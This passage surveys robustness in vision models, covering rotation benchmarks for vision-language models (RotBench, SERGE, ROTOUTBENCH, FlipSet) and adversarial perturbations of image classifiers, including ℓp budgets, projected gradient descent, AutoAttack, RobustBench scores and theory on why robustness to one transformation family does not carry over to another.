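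Vision encoders retain the angle of rotation, at least for familiar pictures. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, took features from the encoders of LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. Linear formulas fitted to these features predicted the rotation with an average error below 3 degrees, although the models themselves failed to state it correctly.

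Gopinath and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each set of images, most of which consisted of one picture turned in 1-degree steps, and held back a random fifth of the angles for testing. A formula fitted to the picture at 41 and 43 degrees, for example, only has to interpolate to 42. The result shows that the features change smoothly with rotation, but not that one formula could predict the angle of a picture it wasn't fitted to, which is what users ask the model to do.

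### RotBench: how far has the image turned?

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) asks vision-language models to identify whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise. It has a main set of 300 images and a smaller set of 50 that was also given to people. Niu and colleagues cropped the images to squares so that the shape of the frame would not reveal the rotation, and discarded pictures such as tabletops seen from directly above. The table shows accuracy on the smaller set.

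| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100% | 25% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

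With 50 images, differences of 10 points between models mean little, but the gap between people and models on sideways images is far larger. High scores at 0 degrees are also weak evidence of ability, because a model that always answers "0" gets 100% there.

A model that recognises sideways images but guesses the direction would average 50% accuracy on images rotated by 90 and 270 degrees. Most of the stronger models score close to that. To test direction alone, Niu and colleagues showed GPT-4o only sideways images from the main set and asked which way each had been turned. It answered "anticlockwise" for 248 of the 300 images turned anticlockwise and for 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answers carried almost no information about direction. GPT-5 did considerably better on this two-way question than expected from its four-way scores. Its errors on the full test came partly from confusing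 sideways images with upright or upside-down ones.

Captions, depth maps and step-by-step reasoning helped little or inconsistently. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down images to about 80%, but its scores at 90 and 270 degrees alternately rose and fell. Some other neural networks can estimate rotation. Gopinath and colleagues cite an earlier convolutional network, trained for the purpose, that estimated tilts within 30 degrees of upright with an average error of 3 degrees.

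A voting method worked better with GPT-4o. It rotates the input by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model for the angle of each version, subtracts the added rotation from each answer and takes the majority. One version is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognises both orientations. With voting, its accuracy was 86%, 88%, 80% and 86% for inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The method needs four runs per image and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

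### SERGE: are two images rotated copies?

Qiu and colleagues built SERGE, a benchmark that includes 1,623 handwritten characters from the 50 scripts of the Omniglot dataset and 800 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They showed models two images at a time and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" Half the pairs match, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For comparison, they asked the models to name the object in the pair.

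| Model | Naming, sketches | Rotation, photographs | Rotation, sketches | Rotation, Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 99.5% | 92.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.5% | 92.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.5% | 77.7% | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96.0% | 64.6% | 52.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.5% | 59.4% | 52.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.0% |

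Qiu and colleagues conclude that models use the object's identity as a shortcut. With photographs, a model can often guess the answer by checking whether both images show a giraffe, for example, but with unfamiliar letters it has to compare shapes. All six models always recognised two identical printed letters as the same, so an inability to compare images doesn't explain the low scores.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both scored about 68% on handwritten English letters, lower than on the mostly unfamiliar scripts of Omniglot. The characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees but the pictures by right angles, so the drop in scores from sketches to characters doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. The naming scores also don't show that models can name rotated objects, because each pair included an unrotated image.

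Many errors also depended on how readily a model answered "yes". Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to nearly every rotation question. Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 64% to 88% on Malayalam characters and from 54% to 83% on Braille, but didn't help Gemini-2.5-Pro. For GPT-5.2 at least, much of the limitation that Qiu and colleagues call fundamental came from how they prompted the model.

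*Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) reports that strong models lost significant accuracy on tests of reading text and charts when the images, shown alone, were rotated or flipped.

### ROTOUTBENCH: what would the image show?

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ROTOUTBENCH to test whether models can predict how text in an image will read after rotation. Its main part has 342 strings of one to five characters that still read as characters after a half-turn. The correct prediction reverses the order of the characters and replaces each with its upside-down counterpart. In separate tasks, the models read the original image, read the rotated image, and predicted the rotated text from the original image alone.

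| Model | Reads original | Reads rotated | Predicts rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 2.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 2.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3% | 96.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3% | 94.7% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.2% | 89.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.7% | 24.0% | 0.3% |
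| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.2% | 12.6% | 1.2% |

The strings in the rotated images are ordinary upright text after a half-turn, so the high scores for reading them don't show robustness to rotation.

Prediction also remained much harder than reading when Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the images with typed text. The failure is therefore not only visual, and may reflect how small models handle spelling puzzles as much as how they handle pictures. In Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal features during prediction partly resembled those for reading the rotated image, but the last layers shifted towards the original string.

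The second part of the benchmark has 68 pairs of pictures that change meaning when turned upside down. The best model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, correctly read 57.4% of the rotated pictures and correctly predicted 26.5%. All nine models tested are small and open, so the results don't show how the leading proprietary models would do.

### FlipSet: what does the monkey see?

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlipSet, which sets a similar problem in a scene. A card with printed characters stands upright on the floor, facing the camera, and a toy monkey sits behind it. The model has to choose which of four options matches what the monkey sees. FlipSet uses 28 strings, each with 12 orderings of the options. The paper tests 103 models with between 1 and 90 billion parameters, from 35 families including Llama, LLaVA, InternVL, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen.

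On average, the models answered 9.0% of the questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 33.9%. In 75.9% of all answers, the models chose the string as it appears from the camera's viewpoint.

However, the answer key treats the monkey's view as the card rotated by 180 degrees in its own plane, so "d" becomes "p". That would be right for a card lying flat on a table between two viewers. From behind an upright card, the monkey would see a blank back or, if the print showed through, a mirror image, in which "d" becomes "b". In one published example, a model answers that "q" will look like "p" from the opposite side, which is correct for a see-through card, but the key requires "b". The share of correct answers is therefore hard to interpret. The finding that models tend to repeat the camera's view is better supported, because repeating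 a string like "81" is wrong under both a rotation and a reflection.

In a control experiment without the monkey, 24 of the models were asked directly for the rotated string. They averaged 26.1%, about the same as guessing, although Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-38B each got about half right. The same models scored 90.4% when they only had to recognise that the monkey's view differs from the camera's.

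### Newer models and image tools

The newest proprietary model tested in these four benchmarks is GPT-5.2, so they can't show what later models are unable to do. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a related task in *Rotated, but How Far?*, using photographs of products on a turntable. Turning an object brings new sides of it into view, so rearranging the pixels of one photograph can't produce the next.

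| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the object turn? | 99.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Small, medium or large turn? | 42.0% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Exact angle, free answer | 26.3% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Which view results from a stated turn? | 36.5% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

GPT-5.4 measured rotations better than GPT-4o but was hardly better at predicting their results. Three smaller open models chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of their answers to multiple-choice questions about the exact angle, and did so even without the pictures. *Spatial-IQ* (2026), another benchmark, reports accuracies ranging from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model on a 90-degree mental rotation task.

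A model that can run code can rotate an image instead of imagining the rotation. One prompt in *TIR-Bench* (2025) tells models to write code that rotates the image by each candidate angle, then check the result. *Thinking with Programming Vision* trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to use code in this way, and they substantially outperformed their base models on rotated and flipped images. With such a tool, a model can predict a rotated string by rotating the image and reading it, which most of the small models in ROTOUTBENCH already do well.

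## Adversarial perturbations as a transformation family

A rotation has one adjustable number, its angle, while an adversarial perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, one for each red, green and blue value of its 1,024 pixels. A search algorithm chooses these changes to make one particular model fail, and a limit on their size is supposed to keep the correct label the same.

### Norms, budgets and worst-case risk

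If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value in the image, the ℓp norm of the whole perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Evaluators mostly use $p = 1$, $p = 2$ and the limit as $p$ goes to infinity. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255. The last column shows what each budget allows on a CIFAR-10 image.

| Norm | What it measures | Example budget ε | What the budget allows |
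|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any value | 8/255 | Every value can move by 8 steps |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | Every value can move by about 2 steps, or a single one by 127 |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the absolute changes | 12 | Every value can move by about 1 step, or twelve across the full range |

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) also describes ℓ0, which counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each one changed. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that most vision studies also keep every altered value between 0 and 1. Otherwise a program could spot the altered images by their impossible pixel values.

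Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the worst-case risk of a classifier $f$ in essentially this way:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big].$$

This risk is 1 minus the worst-case accuracy, which papers on perturbations usually call "robust accuracy".

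### The worst case for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier computes a score $s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A perturbation changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. With an ℓ∞ budget, the most damaging choice for a cat picture is to darken every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by ε:

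$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i\delta_i = -\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose a linear classifier labels a 28 × 28 greyscale image "cat" if its score is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and each of its 784 weights is either 0.05 or −0.05. The absolute weights add up to 39.2, so changing each pixel by 0.1 can lower the score by 3.92, provided no pixel is too dark or too bright to change by that much. This is enough to switch an image with a score of 3 from "cat" to "dog". Its score reaches zero when each pixel changes by 3/39.2, or about 0.077, which is about 20 steps on a 0–255 brightness scale.

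If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.14, 28 times less. With weights of equal size, this ratio is the square root of the number of values, so for a colour image 224 pixels on a side it is 388. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a similar contrast in neural networks. Random noise fools most networks only when its variance is very large, but nearly every image has a tiny adversarial perturbation that fools them.

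With an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the score can fall by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. With an ℓ1 budget of $\varepsilon$, it can fall by at most $\varepsilon\max_i|w_i|$, because changing only the pixel with the largest absolute weight lowers the score most.

### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so there is no such simple formula for the worst perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a bad one by treating the network as linear for one short step at a time. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

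1. Add a small random perturbation to the image, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often between 10 and 100 times, and perhaps start again from another random point.

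In symbols, with Π for the projection and $L$ for the loss,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big[x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\big].$$

Despite its name, projected gradient descent changes the input in the direction that increases the loss. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. If the gradient stays positive for that pixel, its value reaches 108 after four steps, and the projection returns it to 108 after each further step.

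For the linear classifier above, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so PGD finds the exact worst case. For a network, PGD finds a bad perturbation but is not guaranteed to find the worst one. It is still much more reliable for these perturbations than gradient search was for rotations, where it missed most of the harmful ones. Adversarial training runs a short version of PGD on each training image and trains the model on the result.

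### How this differs from a rotation test

The rules $T_\delta(x) = x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ form a transformation family with a stated range. If an evaluator draws $\delta$ from a fixed noise distribution, the perturbed images form a transformed distribution, just as randomly rotated images do, and every model is tested on the same distribution. An attack replaces the random draw with a choice $\delta = A_f(x, y)$ that depends on the image, the label and the model $f$. The attacked images still have a definite distribution for any one model, but that distribution depends on the model, so two models are tested on different images.

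A search for the worst rotation also depends on the model, but Engstrom and colleagues could test every network on the same 775 rotated and shifted versions of each image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to about $10^{3780}$ versions. That is too many to test, so the score depends on the search used.

Like rotations of up to 30 degrees, perturbations within a budget ε don't form a group, since two perturbations of size ε can add up to one of size 2ε. Composing the limited rotations produces rotations by every angle, which still turn a cat picture only into rotated cats, whereas composing perturbations can turn any image into any other. A classifier invariant to all the composed perturbations must therefore give every image the same answer.

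An evaluator can save the images from an attack on one model and use them to test others. The test is then fixed again, because the images no longer depend on the model being tested. Serban and colleagues describe how such images often fool other models, including very different types. However, reusing them is usually a weaker test than running a new attack on each model.

How often a model agrees with people on adversarial images can depend strongly on which models the search targeted. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator, with no ℓp budget, to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two adversarially trained ImageNet models give different answers. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On pictures that targeted a given model, its answers matched people's 48.6% to 51.3%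 of the time across four models. The average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two targeted models agrees with any given person, so these figures show that no model stood out. On pictures that targeted other models, the same four models matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time.

### The worst distribution near P

Worst-case risk has an equivalent description in terms of whole distributions. The Wasserstein-∞ distance between $P$ and another distribution $P'$ is, roughly, the smallest $r$ for which one could turn $P$ into $P'$ by moving every image by at most $r$ and keeping its label. All distributions within distance ε of $P$ form a ball around it, and

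$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \sup_{P':\,W_\infty(P,P')\le\varepsilon}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P'}[f(x)\neq y].$$

To see why the two sides are equal, suppose four images are equally likely and two of them have a misclassified neighbour within ε. Moving those two to their misclassified neighbours gives a distribution in the ball with a 50% error rate. No distribution in the ball can have a higher error rate, because the other two images have no misclassified point within ε.

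The limit applies to each image separately. With more common Wasserstein distances, it would apply to an average over images, so an attacker could leave nine out of ten images unchanged and move the tenth by 10ε.

An adversarial test is therefore meant to find the highest error rate over a set of distributions, whereas a random rotation test measures the error rate on a single distribution. The distribution with the highest error rate generally differs from model to model.

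### Pixel distance and position

Pixel distance can be a very poor measure of how alike two images look, although budgets are usually justified by the assumption that images with similar pixel values look alike. Shifting a black-and-white checkerboard with one-pixel squares one pixel to the right, and continuing the pattern at the edge, swaps black and white. Every pixel value changes by the full range of 1, although most people would see the same texture. In a 28 × 28 image, the ℓ2 distance between the two versions is 28. A plain grey square is half as far from the original by either norm, with an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 and an ℓ2 distance of 14.

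Few photographs are as extreme as the checkerboard, but moving any sharp edge causes large changes in pixel values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 excludes most one-pixel shifts of detailed images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention other measures of perturbation size, including Wasserstein distances. Applied to two images rather than two distributions, these can measure how far brightness has to move across the frame. By that measure, the shifted checkerboard is close to the original.

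Elastic deformations lie between pixel changes and spatial ones. Each pixel $u$ of the new image takes its colour from a slightly displaced point of the old one:

$$x'(u) = x\big(u + \tau(u)\big), \qquad \|\tau(u)\| \le r.$$

A displacement τ that is the same everywhere is a translation. If it grows in proportion to the distance from the centre and points at right angles to the radius, it is approximately a small rotation. Other displacements can bend a straight line or widen one part of a letter. The displacement must vary smoothly, or neighbouring pixels could swap places and break up the picture.

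An elastic deformation of a CIFAR-10 image can have up to 2,048 free parameters, two for each pixel. This is closer to the 3,072 of an ℓ∞ perturbation than to the three needed for a rotation and a shift. However, the deformation must take each pixel's colour from within $r$ pixels of it in the original image, so it can't change a patch of uniformly blue sky, where an ℓ∞ attack could add a faint pattern. It can also move a black outline by a pixel, which no ordinary ℓ∞ budget allows.

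### Small changes that alter the right answer

A small pixel distance doesn't guarantee that two images show the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch easy to recognize. A classifier that ignored all changes of that size would give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label.

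They also prove that this problem has no easy general solution. If a distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as the classification task itself.

Tramèr and colleagues built invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a perturbation within the budget changes the correct label but not the model's prediction, the reverse of a usual adversarial example. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts to align the two. It then changed the original towards that image within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful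 if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Method | Share of digits that got a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

An attack that instead limited the number of altered pixels succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits, and when it succeeded, it changed about 26 pixels on average.

One model is proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as if it had kept its original answer on all of them. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, which is the wrong behaviour when the perturbation has turned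 a 3 into a 5.

Stronger adversarial training made this kind of error more common. One test used automatically generated examples, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, that had changed the label people gave. An ordinary network agreed with the new label on 33% of these examples, and a network adversarially trained at the same budget agreed on none. Even networks adversarially trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

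According to Tramèr and colleagues, a model can ignore such meaningful changes and still score well on ordinary digits because MNIST digits are centred and straightened. As a result, features that have little to do with a digit's identity, such as the number of bright pixels, help to predict the label and are hard to disturb. Training with small rotations and shifts as well as perturbations made the models agree with people more often, but models trained this way with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

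These budgets are unusually large. At 0.5, a perturbation could turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 13 times smaller than 0.4. But Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and some defences have aimed at 32/255. Evaluators need to check the budget in an ℓp test against human judgement, just as they do the range of angles in a rotation test.

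### Weak attacks and AutoAttack

A weak attack, like a weak search for harmful rotations, makes a model look more robust than it is. The attack may take too few steps or use a bad step size. Some defences also make the gradient useless without removing the harmful perturbations, for instance by rounding values or by making the loss almost flat around each image. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or barely moves, so it misses those perturbations and the model's score goes up.

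AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, fixed the procedure so that developers could no longer choose a convenient attack. It combines four:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the ordinary loss.
- A second version that pushes the image towards specific wrong labels.
- A search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and looks only at the model's outputs, so flat gradients don't stop it.

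An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

In results from Reznik and colleagues, models without any special tricks scored lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. On the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-101 scored 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The strongest model, a Swin-L transformer, scored 63.9% and 62.3%.

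RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its CIFAR-10 list for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 includes several defences, published at major conferences or as preprints, that have almost no robustness by this measure. Three of them have accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% under attack. An ordinary network does about as well, with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and zero under attack.

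AutoAttack can miss failures too, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one particular defence. These attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. One defence, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after a longer search. Another defence added a layer based on differential equations to an existing robust network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when the evaluation also included perturbations made for the original network, which suggests that the new layer mainly obstructed the search.

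### The best scores

The table gives the highest scores on the four main RobustBench tests. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The two CIFAR scores for ℓ∞ are from April 2026 and take adaptive attacks into account. The other two come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and reflect AutoAttack alone.

| Test | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
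| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The two scores from AutoAttack alone may be a little high. Both belong to MeanSparse, a method that also had the best AutoAttack scores on the other two tests. Adaptive attacks lowered those scores by 2 to 3 percentage points and moved MeanSparse to second place.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 points on the ℓ2 test, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one.

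The newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and some published results are higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a record ℓ∞ accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack, using a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

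### What scaling has bought

Much of this progress has come from more data and longer training. Wu and colleagues added 50 million generated CIFAR-like images. In shorter runs tested with 40 steps of PGD, accuracy under attack was 56.9% with only real images and 73.8% when nine in ten training images were generated. In their main experiments, one model's score rose from 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the training data (as they counted them) to 72.52% after 6,000, and a larger model's rose from 72.17% after 2,000 to 74.97% after 10,000.

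Further gains seem to require far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, describes a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% with 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted in the same work levels off at about 90%, and reaching that would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many. The survey also reports that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy for networks that limit how fast their outputs can change.

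*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. The attacks in that average were random perturbations, masks, inserted objects and two existing sets of corrupted and redrawn ImageNet images. None of them searched an ℓp ball for the worst case, so the trend is weak evidence of how models would score under AutoAttack.

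*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested whether vision-language models resist image attacks better when they spend more computation on each answer. The attacks used ℓp budgets that included 16/255 and 64/255, both larger than the usual 8/255. The extra computation helped mainly when adversarial training had already given the model some robustness. It did little for FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, whose image encoder had received only light adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that additional reasoning helps only if the model's features for the attacked image still resemble something in its training data.

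## Why robustness to one family does not guarantee robustness to another

A network can classify a photograph correctly at every angle and still misclassify it after a small change to its pixel values. The two tests cover different images, so passing one does not guarantee passing the other, whatever the network has learned. Some researchers make the stronger claim that training a network to resist one family of transformations can make it more vulnerable to another.

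### The basic argument

For two transformation families A and B, the argument has two premises:

1. Robustness to A on the reference images constrains the model's answers only on images that A can produce from them.
2. B produces some images that A cannot.

A classifier can therefore be perfect on A and wrong on every image that only B produces. If we start with a classifier that is always right and make it wrong only on those images, its random accuracy, worst-case accuracy and consistency on A all stay at 100%.

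Rotations and perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 are two families that barely overlap. Rotating a photograph of a cat produces tilted versions of it, and almost none of the roughly $10^{3780}$ perturbed versions match any of them.

The argument shows only that a network can be robust to one family and not to the other. In practice, training might produce features that help with both, and only experiments can show how often it does. Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness did not carry over in their networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, which classified at most 6% of images correctly under every rotation and shift in the grid.

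### When robustness does carry over

If A can produce every image that B can, the second premise is false. For example, a model that withstands all rotations up to 30 degrees also withstands all rotations up to 10. Random accuracy doesn't carry over, because a model's errors may be concentrated at the smaller angles. Some ℓp budgets are also nested, though less obviously. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows every value to change by 2 brightness steps at once. A model that withstands every perturbation within that budget therefore also withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2 steps, but the standard ℓ∞ test allows 8.

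As with the digit 6 and repeated 30-degree rotations, exact invariance on all possible images also extends to compositions. If $H$ is a horizontal flip and $V$ a vertical one, doing both gives a half-turn. A classifier that is invariant to each flip on every image satisfies

$$f(HVx) = f(Vx) = f(x),$$

so it is invariant to half-turns too.

Testing both flips on the reference images does not establish invariance to the half-turn. Those tests compare $f(Hx)$ and $f(Vx)$ with $f(x)$, but the first step of the equation requires that a horizontal flip leave the answer unchanged for the upside-down image $Vx$, which isn't a reference image. A classifier could answer "cat" for every cat photograph and both its flips, but "dog" for the half-turned copy. It would then have perfect scores on both flip tests for cats and get every half-turned cat wrong. To rule this out, the evaluator has to test the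 half-turn itself or prove that the classifier's design makes it invariant on all images.

Exact invariance also has a consequence for adversarial attacks, which Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, point out. A quarter-turn $T$ only rearranges pixels, so rotating a perturbation $\delta$ doesn't change its size, and for a classifier that is exactly invariant to $T$,

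$$f(Tx + T\delta) = f(T(x+\delta)) = f(x+\delta).$$

Every perturbation that fools a rotation-invariant classifier on an upright image has a rotated counterpart that fools it on the rotated image, and vice versa. The classifier is therefore equally robust to adversarial perturbations on upright and rotated images, but the invariance itself doesn't add any adversarial robustness.

### A data model with a built-in conflict

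Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data, no classifier can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. They used a simple data model from earlier work on adversarial robustness. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, $x_0$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

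Each weak feature is a normal random variable whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the sum of many predicts it reliably.

Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 3$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, so that $\eta = 0.03$. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_0$ is right 95% of the time. A second classifier adds up the weak features and uses the sign of the sum. For label +1, the sum has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so it has the wrong sign only when it is more than 3 standard deviations below its mean, which happens 0.13% of the time.

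An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, but it can also lower all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each, which moves their average sum from 300 to −300. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can move the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it can lower the sum by only 2.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 0.06 | ℓ1 attack, 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
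| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% | 50.0% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks with these budgets (Theorem 1). A classifier that always predicts +1 achieves 50%. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

The proof considers an input whose strong feature indicates +1 while its weak features tend to indicate −1. Its label could be +1, with the weak features reversed by an ℓ∞ attack, or −1, with the strong feature reversed by an ℓ1 attack. The two cases produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under these two attacks must therefore add up to 100%, and better attacks can only lower the total.

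Whether a feature is robust depends on the family of changes. The strong feature withstands a tiny change to all features at once, but the weak features are the robust ones when a single feature changes a lot.

### The same conflict with rotations and shifts

Theorem 2 replaces the ℓ1 attack with rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary a little around +1 or −1. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them makes no difference on its own, but a rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N$ = 7 × 7 = 49.

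A classifier can avoid this problem by ignoring all 49 positions and adding up the other weak features, but an ℓ∞ attack then reverses them. If it relies on the strong feature instead, it has to read that feature from a particular position. The weak features vary widely, so for an image with label +1, several of the 49 positions will probably hold a value near −1 by chance. The attacker picks a movement that puts one of those values in the position the classifier reads.

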